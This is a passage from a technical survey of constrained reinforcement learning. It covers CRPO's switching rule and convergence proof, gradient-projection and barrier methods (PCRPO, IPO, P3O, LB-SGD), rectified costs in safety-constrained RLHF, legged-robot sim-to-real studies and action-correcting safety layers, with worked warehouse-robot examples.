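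Differences between implementations complicate all these rankings. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) compared versions of the same algorithms from several software libraries by their ratio of average reward to average cost. For CPO the ratio was 0.56, 0.27 or 0.17, depending on the library. Within the benchmark's own library, CPO, FOCOPS and the Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO all scored between 0.51 and 0.64. CPO's score therefore varied more between libraries than the scores of these four algorithms varied within one library. Programmers can implement many parts of CPO differently, including the cost estimates, the approximate inversion of $H$, the line search and the recovery rule.

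Another problem with the usual cost figures, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), is that they treat rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. The paper proposes a measure based on the longest unbroken run of costly steps, which would distinguish a robot that briefly crosses the forklift zone on every shift from one that occasionally stops there for an hour.

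## Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO)

CPO and PCPO handle both reward and cost in each update, which requires a quadratic approximation and the approximate inversion of a large matrix. Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead takes a step towards higher reward when the current policy meets its cost limits and a step towards lower cost when the policy breaks one. Any unconstrained policy optimiser can perform both kinds of step.

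### The switching rule

Suppose a problem has costs $C_1,\dots,C_m$ with limits $d_1,\dots,d_m$. CRPO also needs a small tolerance $\tau$ and an initially empty list $N_0$ of accepted policies. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Estimate the action-values of the current policy $\pi_t$ for the reward and for every cost, and use them to estimate each cost return $\hat J_{C_i}(\pi_t)$.
2. If $\hat J_{C_i}(\pi_t)\le d_i+\tau$ for every cost, add $\pi_t$ to $N_0$ and take one step that raises the reward.
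3. Otherwise, choose any cost above $d_i+\tau$ and take one step that lowers it, ignoring the reward and the other costs.

After $T$ iterations, CRPO outputs a policy picked uniformly at random from $N_0$. This list does not affect the steps, so the method is primal in the strict sense.

Xu and colleagues analyse CRPO with natural policy gradient steps, which correct the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, as CPO does. The correction becomes very simple for a softmax policy with a separate parameter $w(s,a)$ for each state-action pair,

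$$\pi_w(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp w(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp w(s,a')}.$$

The matrix then drops out, and a reward step only adds a multiple of the estimated action-values to the parameters. In terms of probabilities, with step size $\alpha$,

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\hat Q_t(s,a)\Big).$$

A cost step has the same form, with $-\hat Q_{C_i,t}$ in place of $\hat Q_t$. A reward step raises the probability of actions with high value, and a cost step lowers the probability of actions with high expected cost.

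### Six iterations in the warehouse

The warehouse robot in the earlier example has a budget of 10 steps per shift in the forklift zone and chooses between the shortcut (10 parcels, 20 steps in the zone) and the detour (6 parcels, no steps in the zone). Since each shift is a single decision, $\gamma=0$ and the action-values are these numbers. With $\tau=1$, a policy passes the check if it averages at most 11 steps in the zone. With $\alpha=0.1$, a reward step multiplies the odds of taking the shortcut by $e^{0.1\times(10-6)}\approx1.49$, and a cost step multiplies them by $e^{-0.1\times20}\approx0.14$.

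| Iteration | Probability of shortcut | Steps in zone | Parcels | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 8.00 | reward |
| 2 | 0.60 | 12.0 | 8.39 | cost |
| 3 | 0.17 | 3.4 | 6.67 | reward |
| 4 | 0.23 | 4.6 | 6.93 | reward |
| 5 | 0.31 | 6.2 | 7.24 | reward |
| 6 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 7.61 | reward |

The seventh policy is the same as the first, so the cycle repeats. If training stopped after the first iteration, the latest policy would be 2 steps over budget, which is one reason to output a policy from $N_0$ instead of the latest one. A policy drawn at random from the five accepted policies delivers 7.29 parcels on average, compared with 8 for the best policy within the budget.

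A smaller step size brings the policies closer together. With $\alpha=0.01$, the run settles into a cycle whose accepted policies take the shortcut on 51% to 55% of shifts. They average 8.12 parcels and 10.6 steps in the zone, which beats the constrained optimum only because the tolerance lets them exceed the limit. An owner who cannot accept that could train with a limit of 9 and a tolerance of 1. Accepted policies would then stay within 10 steps, but the optimum for a limit of 9 is 7.8 parcels.

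### The convergence theorem

The main theorem of Xu and colleagues covers finite sets of states and actions, bounded rewards and costs, and the softmax policy above. With a suitable step size and tolerance, and sufficiently accurate value estimates, the following holds with high probability:

$$J(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}[J(\pi_{\text{out}})]\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}}\right),$$

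and the same expression bounds $\mathbb{E}[J_{C_i}(\pi_{\text{out}})]-d_i$ for every cost. Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy that meets the limits, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the expectation is over the random draw from $N_0$. The tolerance shrinks at the same rate, so more iterations permit a stricter check. To halve both errors, CRPO needs four times as many iterations.

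CRPO can start from a policy that violates the constraints. The argument does not require Slater's condition, because CRPO is only compared with a policy that satisfies the constraints, which need not satisfy them strictly. CRPO also reaches the global optimum, even though the problem is not convex in the policy.

The constants, however, are large. For a grid with 100 states, 4 actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the expression is about $20{,}000/\sqrt T$ if the hidden constant is 1. Reducing it to 1, which is 1% of the largest possible cost return, would take 400 million iterations. Each iteration also includes a new evaluation of the policy. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so for estimates accurate to order $1/\sqrt T$, the number of samples per iteration must grow at least in proportion to $T$.

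A second theorem covers two-layer neural networks. The rate is still $1/\sqrt T$, but there is an added error that falls only as $m^{-1/8}$, where $m$ is the width of the network, so halving this error requires a network 256 times as wide.

### Why switching converges

The proof tracks one quantity, the average KL divergence from the optimal policy to the current one,

$$D_t=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

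It is simplest to follow with exact value estimates. A reward step then gives

$$D_{t+1}\le D_t-\alpha\,\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big)+K\alpha^2,$$

where the constant $K$ accounts for the curvature that a finite step ignores. If the current policy earns much less than the optimal one, a small enough step must move it closer to $\pi^*$.

A cost step also moves the policy closer to $\pi^*$. CRPO takes a cost step only when the chosen cost return exceeds $d_i+\tau$, while the cost return of $\pi^*$ is at most $d_i$. The optimal policy is therefore better by more than $\tau$ on this cost, and the same calculation gives $D_{t+1}\le D_t-\alpha\tau+K\alpha^2$. Since $\pi^*$ satisfies all the constraints, this argument holds for any violated cost. CRPO can therefore lower any one of them and still approach $\pi^*$, even if the step temporarily raises another cost.

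Adding up all $T$ iterations, and using the fact that $D_T$ cannot be negative, gives

$$\sum_{t\in N_0}\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big)+\tau\,n_{\text{cost}}\ \le\ \frac{D_0}{\alpha}+K\alpha T,$$

where $n_{\text{cost}}$ is the number of cost steps. With $\alpha$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the right side grows only as $\sqrt T$. A tolerance proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ can therefore be large enough that $\tau T/2$ is at least as large as the right side.

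If more than half the iterations are cost steps, their term alone exceeds the right side. The sum over $N_0$ must then be negative, so the accepted policies earn more on average than $\pi^*$, which they can do by using the tolerance, as in the warehouse. If at least half the iterations are reward steps, dividing by their number shows that the average shortfall is at most $\tau$. In both cases $N_0$ contains at least one policy. With $\tau=0$ the argument would fail, because every iteration could be a cost step without bringing the policy measurably closer to $\pi^*$.

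The guarantee is stronger for the constraints than for the reward. With exact estimates, every policy in $N_0$ exceeds its limits by at most $\tau$, because each one passed the check. The reward bound holds only for the average, and the third policy in the table shows how far below it a single accepted policy can fall. Estimation errors weaken both bounds, since the algorithm can underestimate a policy's cost and so add it to $N_0$.

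Xu and colleagues also tested CRPO on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Acrobot, where it swings up a two-link arm. CRPO outperformed a primal-dual baseline on both. It held the costs close to their limits, while the baseline tended to enforce the limits too strongly or too weakly. Both tasks are small compared with those in Safety-Gymnasium.

### Oscillation and conflicting gradients

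In the warehouse cycle, one cost step undoes five reward steps, partly because the routes differ by 20 in cost but only by 4 in reward. A trust region that makes both kinds of step the same size would correct this imbalance, but the policy would still cross the limit repeatedly. In *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) attribute these repeated crossings to the hard switch. CRPO acts to reduce cost only after a violation, so it goes back and forth when a cost is near its threshold. They add that reward and cost gradients often conflict, and when they do, each step partly cancels the one before.

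Their algorithm, projection constraint-rectified policy optimisation (PCRPO), softens the switch with a band around the limit. Above the band it takes a pure cost step, and below the band a pure reward step. Inside the band it combines the reward gradient $g_r$ with $g_c$, the direction that lowers the cost. If the angle between them is at most 90°, PCRPO averages them. If the angle is larger, it first removes from each gradient the part that works against the other,

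$$g_r^+=g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c,\qquad g_c^+=g_c-\frac{g_c\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r,$$

and then averages the results.

In the two-parameter example used for CPO, the reward gradient is $(1,1)$ and the direction that lowers the cost is $(-1,0)$. The angle between them is 135°. The projected gradients are $(0,1)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$, and their average is $(-0.25,0.75)$. A small step in this direction raises the reward and lowers the cost. Averaging the original gradients would give $(0,0.5)$, which raises the reward but leaves the cost unchanged.

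Projection cannot help when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because both projected gradients are then zero. A policy whose only parameter is the probability of taking the shortcut always has this problem, since every change that delivers more parcels also adds time in the zone. PCRPO would stop changing such a policy once it entered the band, even above the limit, until the band became narrow enough to exclude it.

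Gu and colleagues prove that a combined step improves performance for all angles below 180°, given smooth objectives and a small enough step size. They measure performance as the unweighted sum of the reward objective and the negative cost, so their theorem, unlike the CRPO theorem, does not bound the constraint violation.

In experiments, PCRPO achieved better reward and cost curves than CRPO on a simulated walker and on a humanoid that had to stand up. The walker's cost limit was 40, and in one setting the band ran from 20 to 60 and narrowed to zero width during training. The cost then converged to the limit, whereas with a fixed band it converged to the band's edge. To encourage exploration, the runs optimised safety only after the first 640,000 steps, so they give no evidence that a softer switch prevents violations early in training.

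PCRPO also did well on tasks that penalise a hopper and an ant for moving too fast, earning more reward than PCPO on both, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit. The PPO-Lagrangian result may depend on the settings, because Belouadah and colleagues later measured its final cost as just under the limit of 25 for both robots.

### Why CSPO is not a primal method

Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO), which Belouadah and colleagues presented in 2026, also aims to reduce oscillation near the limit. Its correction resembles PCPO's projection. If the current policy exceeds its limit by $g>0$ and the constraint has gradient $\nabla g$, the nearest point on the linearised boundary is $g/\|\nabla g\|$ away in parameter space. When $g=5$, this distance is 0.5 if the gradient has length 10, but 5 if it has length 1. A correction of fixed strength would overshoot in the steep case or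 be too slow in the flat one.

CSPO turns this distance into a penalty that vanishes when the policy meets its limit. The total weight on the cost gradient becomes

$$\lambda_k+\kappa\,\frac{\max(0,g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2+\varepsilon},$$

where $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The second term responds to the current violation at once, without waiting for $\lambda$ to grow.

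The first term is a stored Lagrange multiplier. CSPO updates it after each round of policy changes by adding a multiple of the current overspend, which makes the method primal-dual. The correction fades as the policy approaches the limit from above, but the reward gradient may still push towards higher cost. Without $\lambda$, the policy would then settle above the limit, where the two balance. CRPO avoids this by ignoring the reward until the policy passes the check.

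Belouadah and colleagues show that, for general smooth policies, CSPO approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, to an accuracy of $\varepsilon_0$ within a number of iterations proportional to $\varepsilon_0^{-6}$. CRPO approaches the global optimum within a number of iterations proportional to $\varepsilon_0^{-2}$, but this result holds only with the softmax table.

### Rectified updates in language models

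Developers can fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next word or word fragment, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores the finished response. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a cost model for harmfulness and limits the expected cost. It balances reward against cost with a multiplier that changes during training, so it is primal-dual. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) starts from the same constrained problem but replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

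A limit on an average has the same weakness here as in the warehouse. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a response is unsafe if its cost is above zero, and a model answers two prompts with costs of $-10$ and $5$. The average is $-2.5$, so the model satisfies the constraint even though the second answer is unsafe.

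Their method, RePO, replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so that very safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones. In the example the average becomes 2.5, which violates the constraint. RePO then divides each training batch into safe and unsafe responses. Safe responses contribute only their reward objective $L_r$ to the update, while each unsafe one contributes

$$\frac{L_r-\lambda_t L_c}{1+\lambda_t},$$

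where $L_c$ is the corresponding objective for cost. As $\lambda_t$ grows, the reward part of this expression disappears, and the update approaches CRPO's rule applied to individual responses: improve reward where the response is safe and reduce cost where it isn't. But RePO keeps the multiplier $\lambda_t$, so despite the word "rectified" in its name it is not a multiplier-free switching method.

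The stricter constraint also makes the multiplier harder to justify. The rectified cost is never negative, so no model can make its average negative, and Slater's condition fails. There may then be no finite multiplier large enough to enforce the constraint exactly.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. In one experiment, the initial model's average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make it safer, but training with the rectified cost reduced the number of unsafe responses. They considered using a projection like PCPO's for the same purpose, but thought it might be infeasible because it would require searching an enormous space of possible responses.

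### Where the training environment enters

CRPO chooses between reward and cost steps by comparing $\hat J_{C_i}(\pi_t)$, estimated from trajectories in the training environment, with $d_i+\tau$. The action-values that determine the direction of each step come from the same data. All returns in the convergence theorem, and the optimal policy, are also defined under the training kernel.

On the slippery floor, where the shortcut takes 25 steps in the zone, the first of the five accepted policies in the table would fail the check and the other four would pass. In the run with smaller steps, all the accepted policies in the cycle would fail, with averages from 12.7 to 13.7. The run with larger steps left some margin only because its cost steps overshot, and this margin disappeared when the smaller steps improved convergence. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained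 Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* reports such failures for CRPO in its own experiments and adapts the algorithm to use worst-case returns.

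## Interior-point methods with a logarithmic barrier

CRPO and CPO respond to a limit only when the policy has crossed it or is about to. Interior-point policy optimisation (*IPO*; Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) responds earlier by adding a penalty to the objective. The penalty is small while the cost return is far below its limit and grows without bound as the cost return approaches it. Engineers have since used a version of the method on real walking robots, which provides some evidence of how such policies behave outside the simulator.

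### The barrier as a multiplier

With $m$ costs, IPO maximises

$$J(\pi)+\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^m\log\big(d_i-J_{C_i}(\pi)\big).$$

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the slack $d_i-J_{C_i}$ shrinks to zero. The parameter $t>0$ determines how suddenly this happens. With a large $t$, the penalty has almost no effect until the policy is very close to the constraint limit.

In each iteration, IPO runs the current policy, estimates the advantages and cost returns, and takes gradient steps on this objective. It replaces $J$ with PPO's objective, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. IPO doesn't need to invert a matrix, and each additional constraint only adds another logarithm to the objective.

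The gradient of the objective is

$$\nabla J(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{1}{t\,(d_i-J_{C_i}(\pi))}\,\nabla J_{C_i}(\pi),$$

which is the gradient of the Lagrangian with $1/(t\times\text{slack})$ as the multiplier. With $t=20$, this weight is 0.1 at a slack of 0.5 and 1 at a slack of 0.05. IPO recalculates it from the current policy and carries nothing forward, so the method is primal and avoids the lag of a stored multiplier.

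### How much slack the barrier leaves

If the warehouse robot takes the shortcut with probability $p$, it delivers $6+4p$ parcels and spends $20p$ steps in the zone, where the limit is 10 steps. Each extra step in the zone therefore gains 0.2 parcels. IPO converges to the policy where the barrier's weight, $1/(t \times \text{slack})$, equals this gain, so the slack is $1/(0.2t)=5/t$ steps. With $t=2$, the robot stays 2.5 steps under the limit and delivers 7.5 parcels. With $t=20$, it stays 0.25 steps under and delivers 7.95. The best policy within the limit delivers 8 parcels, so IPO falls short by $1/t$ parcels in both cases.

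Liu and colleagues give a general bound of $m/t$ on how far IPO's reward falls short of the best possible within the limits, where $m$ is the number of constraints. At the point where IPO stops, they set each multiplier to $\lambda_i=1/(t\times\text{slack}_i)$. Each product of multiplier and slack is then $1/t$, so the Lagrangian exceeds the policy's reward by $m/t$. If the policy also maximises the Lagrangian for these multipliers, the Lagrangian's value is an upper bound on the reward any policy within the limits can achieve, so the shortfall is at most $m/t$.

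The theorem requires a solution strictly inside the limits, and its proof also assumes that a point with zero gradient maximises the Lagrangian. That assumption holds for convex problems, and *Parallel Optimization of Polynomials for Large-scale Problems in Stability and Control* (2017) also makes convexity a condition for barrier methods to converge as $t$ grows. Although the CMDP is not convex in the policy, it is convex in the occupation measure, which makes the argument valid if the policy class contains every policy. But training a neural network policy may stop at a point that is worse than the bound allows. The theorem also concerns PPO's clipped objective, so $m/t$ measures only the loss from the barrier.

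A larger $t$ reduces this loss but makes the update more sensitive to noise. Suppose the robot's estimate of its slack can be off by 0.1 in either direction. With $t=2$, the barrier's weight lies between 0.19 and 0.21, but with $t=20$ it lies between 0.14 and 0.33. With $t=200$, the slack is only 0.025, so the estimate can be negative, in which case the logarithm is undefined. Liu and colleagues found that a larger $t$ gave higher reward and higher cost but slower convergence. Because reward and cost both increase with $t$, they suggest choosing $t$ by binary search.

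IPO must also start from a policy that meets every limit, and a randomly initialised network often doesn't. Even when the starting policy does, a gradient step of fixed size can move it past a limit despite the barrier.

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and a primal-dual method on Gather, Circle and a running task with a speed limit, using ten seeds. IPO earned more reward than CPO at a lower cost, although CPO converged faster. The primal-dual method matched IPO's final policy in Gather but varied more during training, and it did worse in the other two tasks. They then relaxed the limit in Gather from 0.1 bombs to 1, which was above the initial policy's average of about 0.8. CPO's cost rose to the new limit, while IPO's fell to about 0.25, because the barrier term rewards lower cost even well inside the limit. Part of the difference may come from the underlying optimisers, PPO for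 IPO and TRPO for CPO.

### Slack that ignores the dynamics

The slack depends on $t$ and on the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, neither of which measures how far the deployment environment may differ from the training environment. With $t=20$, the robot takes the shortcut on 48.75% of shifts. If the floor is slippery and each crossing takes 25 steps, it averages 12.2 steps per shift in the zone. With $t=2.5$, it would have stayed 2 steps under its limit in training, which happens to be just enough slack for this floor.

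That agreement is a coincidence. If the owner awarded two points per parcel instead of one, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier would double and the slack would halve to 1 step. The same robot on the same slippery floor would then average 11.25 steps, so changing only the units of reward would remove the protection.

Liu and colleagues tested IPO with random noise added to the outcome of the agent's actions, and it still converged to a satisfactory policy at a moderate noise level. But IPO trained with the noise present, so the test shows that it can learn in a noisy environment, not that a policy trained without noise would still meet its limit when noise appears.

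### Safe exploration and its sample cost

IPO has no proof that the policies it tries during training are safe. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, give one for LB-SGD, a related algorithm that follows the gradient of the same kind of barrier but chooses its step sizes from the data. They write the constraints as utilities that must stay above zero, which correspond to the slack here, and use $\eta$ for $1/t$.

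The algorithm estimates the slack and its gradient from complete trajectories, so it doesn't need a simulator that can restart from an arbitrary state. It then computes a lower confidence bound on the slack and shortens the next step as this bound shrinks. Near the limit, it also needs much more accurate estimates, because computing the barrier's gradient involves dividing by the slack. For a fixed accuracy, the number of trajectories grows with the inverse fourth power of the slack, so halving the slack requires 16 times as many.

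With high probability, every policy the algorithm tries meets all the constraints with a slack of at least a constant times $\eta$. The final policy is close to optimal, apart from an error that depends on how well the policy class can represent good policies. The total number of samples grows as $\varepsilon^{-6}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 64 times as many samples. An earlier method needs only 16 times as many, but it guarantees zero violation only on average over the iterations.

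These rates omit very large constants. For one constraint, the sample bound includes the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$, which is $10^{44}$ at $\gamma=0.99$, and each further constraint multiplies it by $10^{24}$. No experiment could collect that much data. The result therefore shows that safe exploration is possible in principle, but it doesn't give a usable sample size.

The proof also needs several conditions:

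- The designer must know a starting policy that meets every constraint with room to spare.
- Near the limits, there must always be some direction that moves the policy away from all of them at a minimum rate. Without it, the slack can shrink to the order of $e^{-1/\eta}$, about two billionths at $\eta=0.05$.
- The policy must keep exploring. Softmax policies fail this condition as they become deterministic, unless the designer restricts their parameters.

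In a grid world, both IPO and LB-SGD explored safely. Ni and Kamgarpour had to tune IPO's step size by hand, while LB-SGD needed no tuning but used more samples per iteration near the constraint limit. LB-SGD's guarantee applies only to the environment in which it learns, and only while the dynamics there stay the same.

### Exact penalties

The barrier gives up some reward to stay inside the limit. An exact penalty avoids this loss by applying only when a policy exceeds the limit. Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O), from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is in essence

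$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)-\kappa\sum_{i=1}^m\max\big(0,\,J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that this problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. In the warehouse, the best policy is the coin toss if $\kappa$ is above 0.2 and always taking the shortcut if it is below 0.2. Unlike the weight of the barrier, $\kappa$ can stay finite, and training can start from a policy that breaks the limits.

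But the optimal multipliers are unknown, and a very large $\kappa$ increases the worst-case error of the objective. P3O predicts the cost from the old policy's state distribution, as CPO does, and the worst-case error of the whole objective is proportional to $\kappa m\sqrt\delta$, where $\delta$ is the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. Zhang and colleagues propose either raising $\kappa$ gradually up to a cap or rescaling the advantages so that one fixed $\kappa$ works across tasks.

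P3O's penalty is zero whenever the predicted cost is within the limit, so when the constraint conflicts with the reward, the policy tends to settle at the limit. The coin toss averages 12.5 steps on the slippery floor, slightly more than the barrier's policy at $t=20$.

### Eleven constraints on a walking robot

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained legged robots with a modified IPO to save engineering time. Earlier controllers of this kind combined up to 14 reward terms, whose weights took months to tune. Kim and colleagues kept three terms, which rewarded following speed commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. They expressed the other requirements as constraints.

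Six of the eleven constraints limit how often something undesirable happens: a joint's angle, speed or torque goes out of range, a part other than the feet touches the ground, the body is badly placed or tilted, or the robot departs from the intended gait. The other five limit the averages of unwanted body motion, foot slippage, foot clearance, foot height and asymmetry. Many of these limits have physical units, and the allowed ranges for joint speed and torque came directly from the robot's description file.

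Kim and colleagues replaced PPO with TRPO, whose line search can check the constraints before it accepts a step. Because a randomly initialised robot breaks many limits at once, they also let each limit move with the policy:

$$d_i^{(k)}=\max\big(d_i,\ J_{C_i}(\pi_k)+\alpha d_i\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.02$, every policy has a slack of at least 2% of the original limit, so the logarithm is always defined at the start of an update. However, the barrier's weight can no longer exceed $1/(t\alpha d_i)$, so the barrier steadily pushes a policy over the original limit back towards it but no longer acts as a hard limit.

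The effect is visible in their simulated results for Raibo, a four-legged robot, after 1.6 billion time steps:

| Method | Joint angle out of range (limit 0.025) | Foot slippage, m/s (limit 0.2) | Unwanted body motion (limit 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, $t=10$, $\alpha=0.02$ | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| IPO, $t=100$, $\alpha=0.02$ | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| IPO, $t=1000$, $\alpha=0.02$ | 0.023 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
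| IPO, $t=100$, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.015 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| P3O | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Raising either $t$ or $\alpha$ tenfold cuts the maximum weight to a tenth, and either change left the unwanted body motion more than a quarter above its limit. With $t=10$, the costs were far below their limits, but the robot followed speed commands less well. Kim and colleagues used $t=100$ and $\alpha=0.02$ for all seven of their robots, six with four legs and one with two, and every robot met all its constraints in simulation.

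P3O ended at or near several limits, as expected from its penalty. It earned less reward than IPO and scored lower on crossing difficult terrain (0.781 against 0.811), though the difference in terrain scores is smaller than their spread. CPO's computation time grew in proportion to the number of constraints, while IPO's hardly changed.

### From simulator to robot

Kim and colleagues used the barrier only to train a "teacher" policy, which received information available only in simulation, such as ground friction. They then trained a second network, the "student", to imitate the teacher using the robot's own sensors, with no constraint in the student's training objective. They installed the student on two physical robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, without further training.

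They tested both on stairs, slippery hills, soft ground and loose planks. Raibo ran at 2 m/s over grass and climbed slopes of about 32°. From roughly 25 minutes of Raibo's outdoor sensor data, they calculated the costs for three of the constraints:

| Constraint | Limit | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

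All three costs were well under the limit. The onboard sensors could not directly measure the quantities used to compute most of the other costs, including foot slippage and unwanted ground contact, which probably depend more on the terrain.

The training also used domain randomisation, in which the simulator repeatedly draws new physical properties so that the policy has to cope with many kernels. Kim and colleagues varied the sensor noise, motor friction, controller gains, foot positions and shapes, ground friction and control delay. They also generated five types of terrain and made them harder as the teacher improved.

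It is hard to tell how much the barrier contributed to the result on the robot. Its contribution in simulation is fairly clear, because it kept the joint-angle cost 40% below the limit while P3O left no margin. But Kim and colleagues did not report the same measurements on the robot for the P3O policy or for a policy trained without randomisation. The barrier policy's joint-angle cost more than halved between simulation and the outdoor routes, perhaps because the simulated terrain was harder. If P3O's cost had fallen in the same proportion, it would also have met the limit.

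### Why randomisation needs its own margin

Domain randomisation does not guarantee the constraint either. It usually limits the average cost over the simulated environments, and As, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPiDR* that this average can understate the cost in the real environment. Suppose half of the simulated warehouse floors are dry and half are slippery, so that the shortcut takes 22.5 steps on average. The robot is then allowed to use it on 44% of shifts, but on a slippery floor this averages 11.1 steps per shift, which is over the limit.

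SPiDR adds a margin that depends on the dynamics. For each state and action, it asks several randomised simulators for the next state, measures the variance $v(s,a)$ of their answers and replaces the cost with

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed degree of pessimism. The policy then has a reason to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree, such as a manoeuvre that ends in a stumble only on some surfaces. Any algorithm for constrained problems can use the new cost, including IPO.

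As and colleagues prove that the resulting policy meets the limit in the real environment if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the error in the simulated dynamics. They cannot check this condition without real data. If every simulator leaves out the same physical effect, their predictions agree, and the penalty is small even where the shared error is large. Still, in tests on two physical robots, SPiDR met the constraints without training on the hardware, while ordinary domain randomisation was often unsafe in their experiments.

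### Hardware studies since 2025

Recent work on legged robots has mostly kept the idea of a barrier but removed its infinite penalty. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025), a study of a one-legged robot that performs flips, uses the logarithm only while the slack is above a small value $\delta$ and a quadratic below that point. The slope is $1/\delta$ where the two curves join, $2/\delta$ at the limit and $3/\delta$ at a distance $\delta$ beyond it, so violations are penalized heavily but training can continue. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses a penalty that starts before the limit and whose slope falls to zero at the limit, on the grounds that the ordinary barrier's very large gradients make training unstable. Both penalties apply to individual time steps, so neither inherits IPO's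 bound of $m/t$ for expected costs.

*ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared IPO, P3O, CRPO and PPO-Lagrangian in simulation as ways to limit the energy use of BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid, while walking. PPO-Lagrangian, which stores a multiplier, reached the lowest energy use and converged quickly and stably, so Huang and colleagues chose it for the physical robot. On the robot, it used about 2.3 times less energy than a PPO controller with an energy term in its reward, and about 6 times less than a controller that planned its movements from a model. They suggest that humanoids are harder than four-legged robots because fewer policies walk at all, and several constraints together can restrict the search too much.

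Training on the robot itself remains difficult. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), which includes learning on a physical four-legged robot, states that constrained methods for locomotion have yet to guarantee near-zero violations, especially during learning. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pairs the learned policy with a model-based controller that can enforce constraints on the robot's movements during both training and deployment, so safety no longer depends only on how much slack the policy learned to leave in the simulator. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a six-legged robot on stairs and snow-covered slopes.

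## Safety layers and Lyapunov functions

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a limit on expected cost cannot guarantee that any individual action is safe. A safety layer checks each action just before the agent takes it and changes it if necessary. Lyapunov methods keep the limit on total expected cost but turn it into a separate condition for every state. Both approaches must predict an action's consequences, so both depend on the transition kernel.

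### Correcting an action before the agent takes it

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) wanted agents that control physical systems, such as the cooling unit of a data centre, never to break a constraint, even while learning. Their safety signal $z(s)$ is a quantity, such as a temperature, that the agent observes in every state and must keep below a limit $z_{\max}$. The policy outputs an action $\mu(s)$, a vector of continuous settings such as motor speeds.

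Before training starts, they fit a small neural network $g(s)$ to predict how an action changes the signal:

$$z(s')\approx z(s)+g(s)^\top a.$$

Each entry of $g(s)$ is the signal's sensitivity to one component of the action. The sensitivities can depend on the state in any way, but the prediction is linear in the action. The network learns from individual recorded transitions, so training it doesn't require knowing which policy produced them.

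The safety layer then looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal whose predicted signal is within the limit:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|a-\mu(s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z(s)+g(s)^\top a\le z_{\max}.$$

The Lagrangian adds $\lambda\,(z(s)+g(s)^\top a-z_{\max})$ to the squared distance. Setting its derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a=\mu(s)-\lambda g(s)$, so any correction runs directly against the sensitivities. If the proposal already meets the limit, then $\lambda=0$ and the action doesn't change. Otherwise the corrected action lies exactly on the limit, and substituting it into the constraint gives $\lambda$. One formula covers both cases:

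$$a^*=\mu(s)-\lambda^* g(s),\qquad \lambda^*=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{z(s)+g(s)^\top\mu(s)-z_{\max}}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right).$$

The numerator is the predicted overshoot. PCPO's projection has the same form, but it moves the policy's parameters once per update, while the safety layer moves the action at every time step. The layer computes a new multiplier for each action and then discards it.

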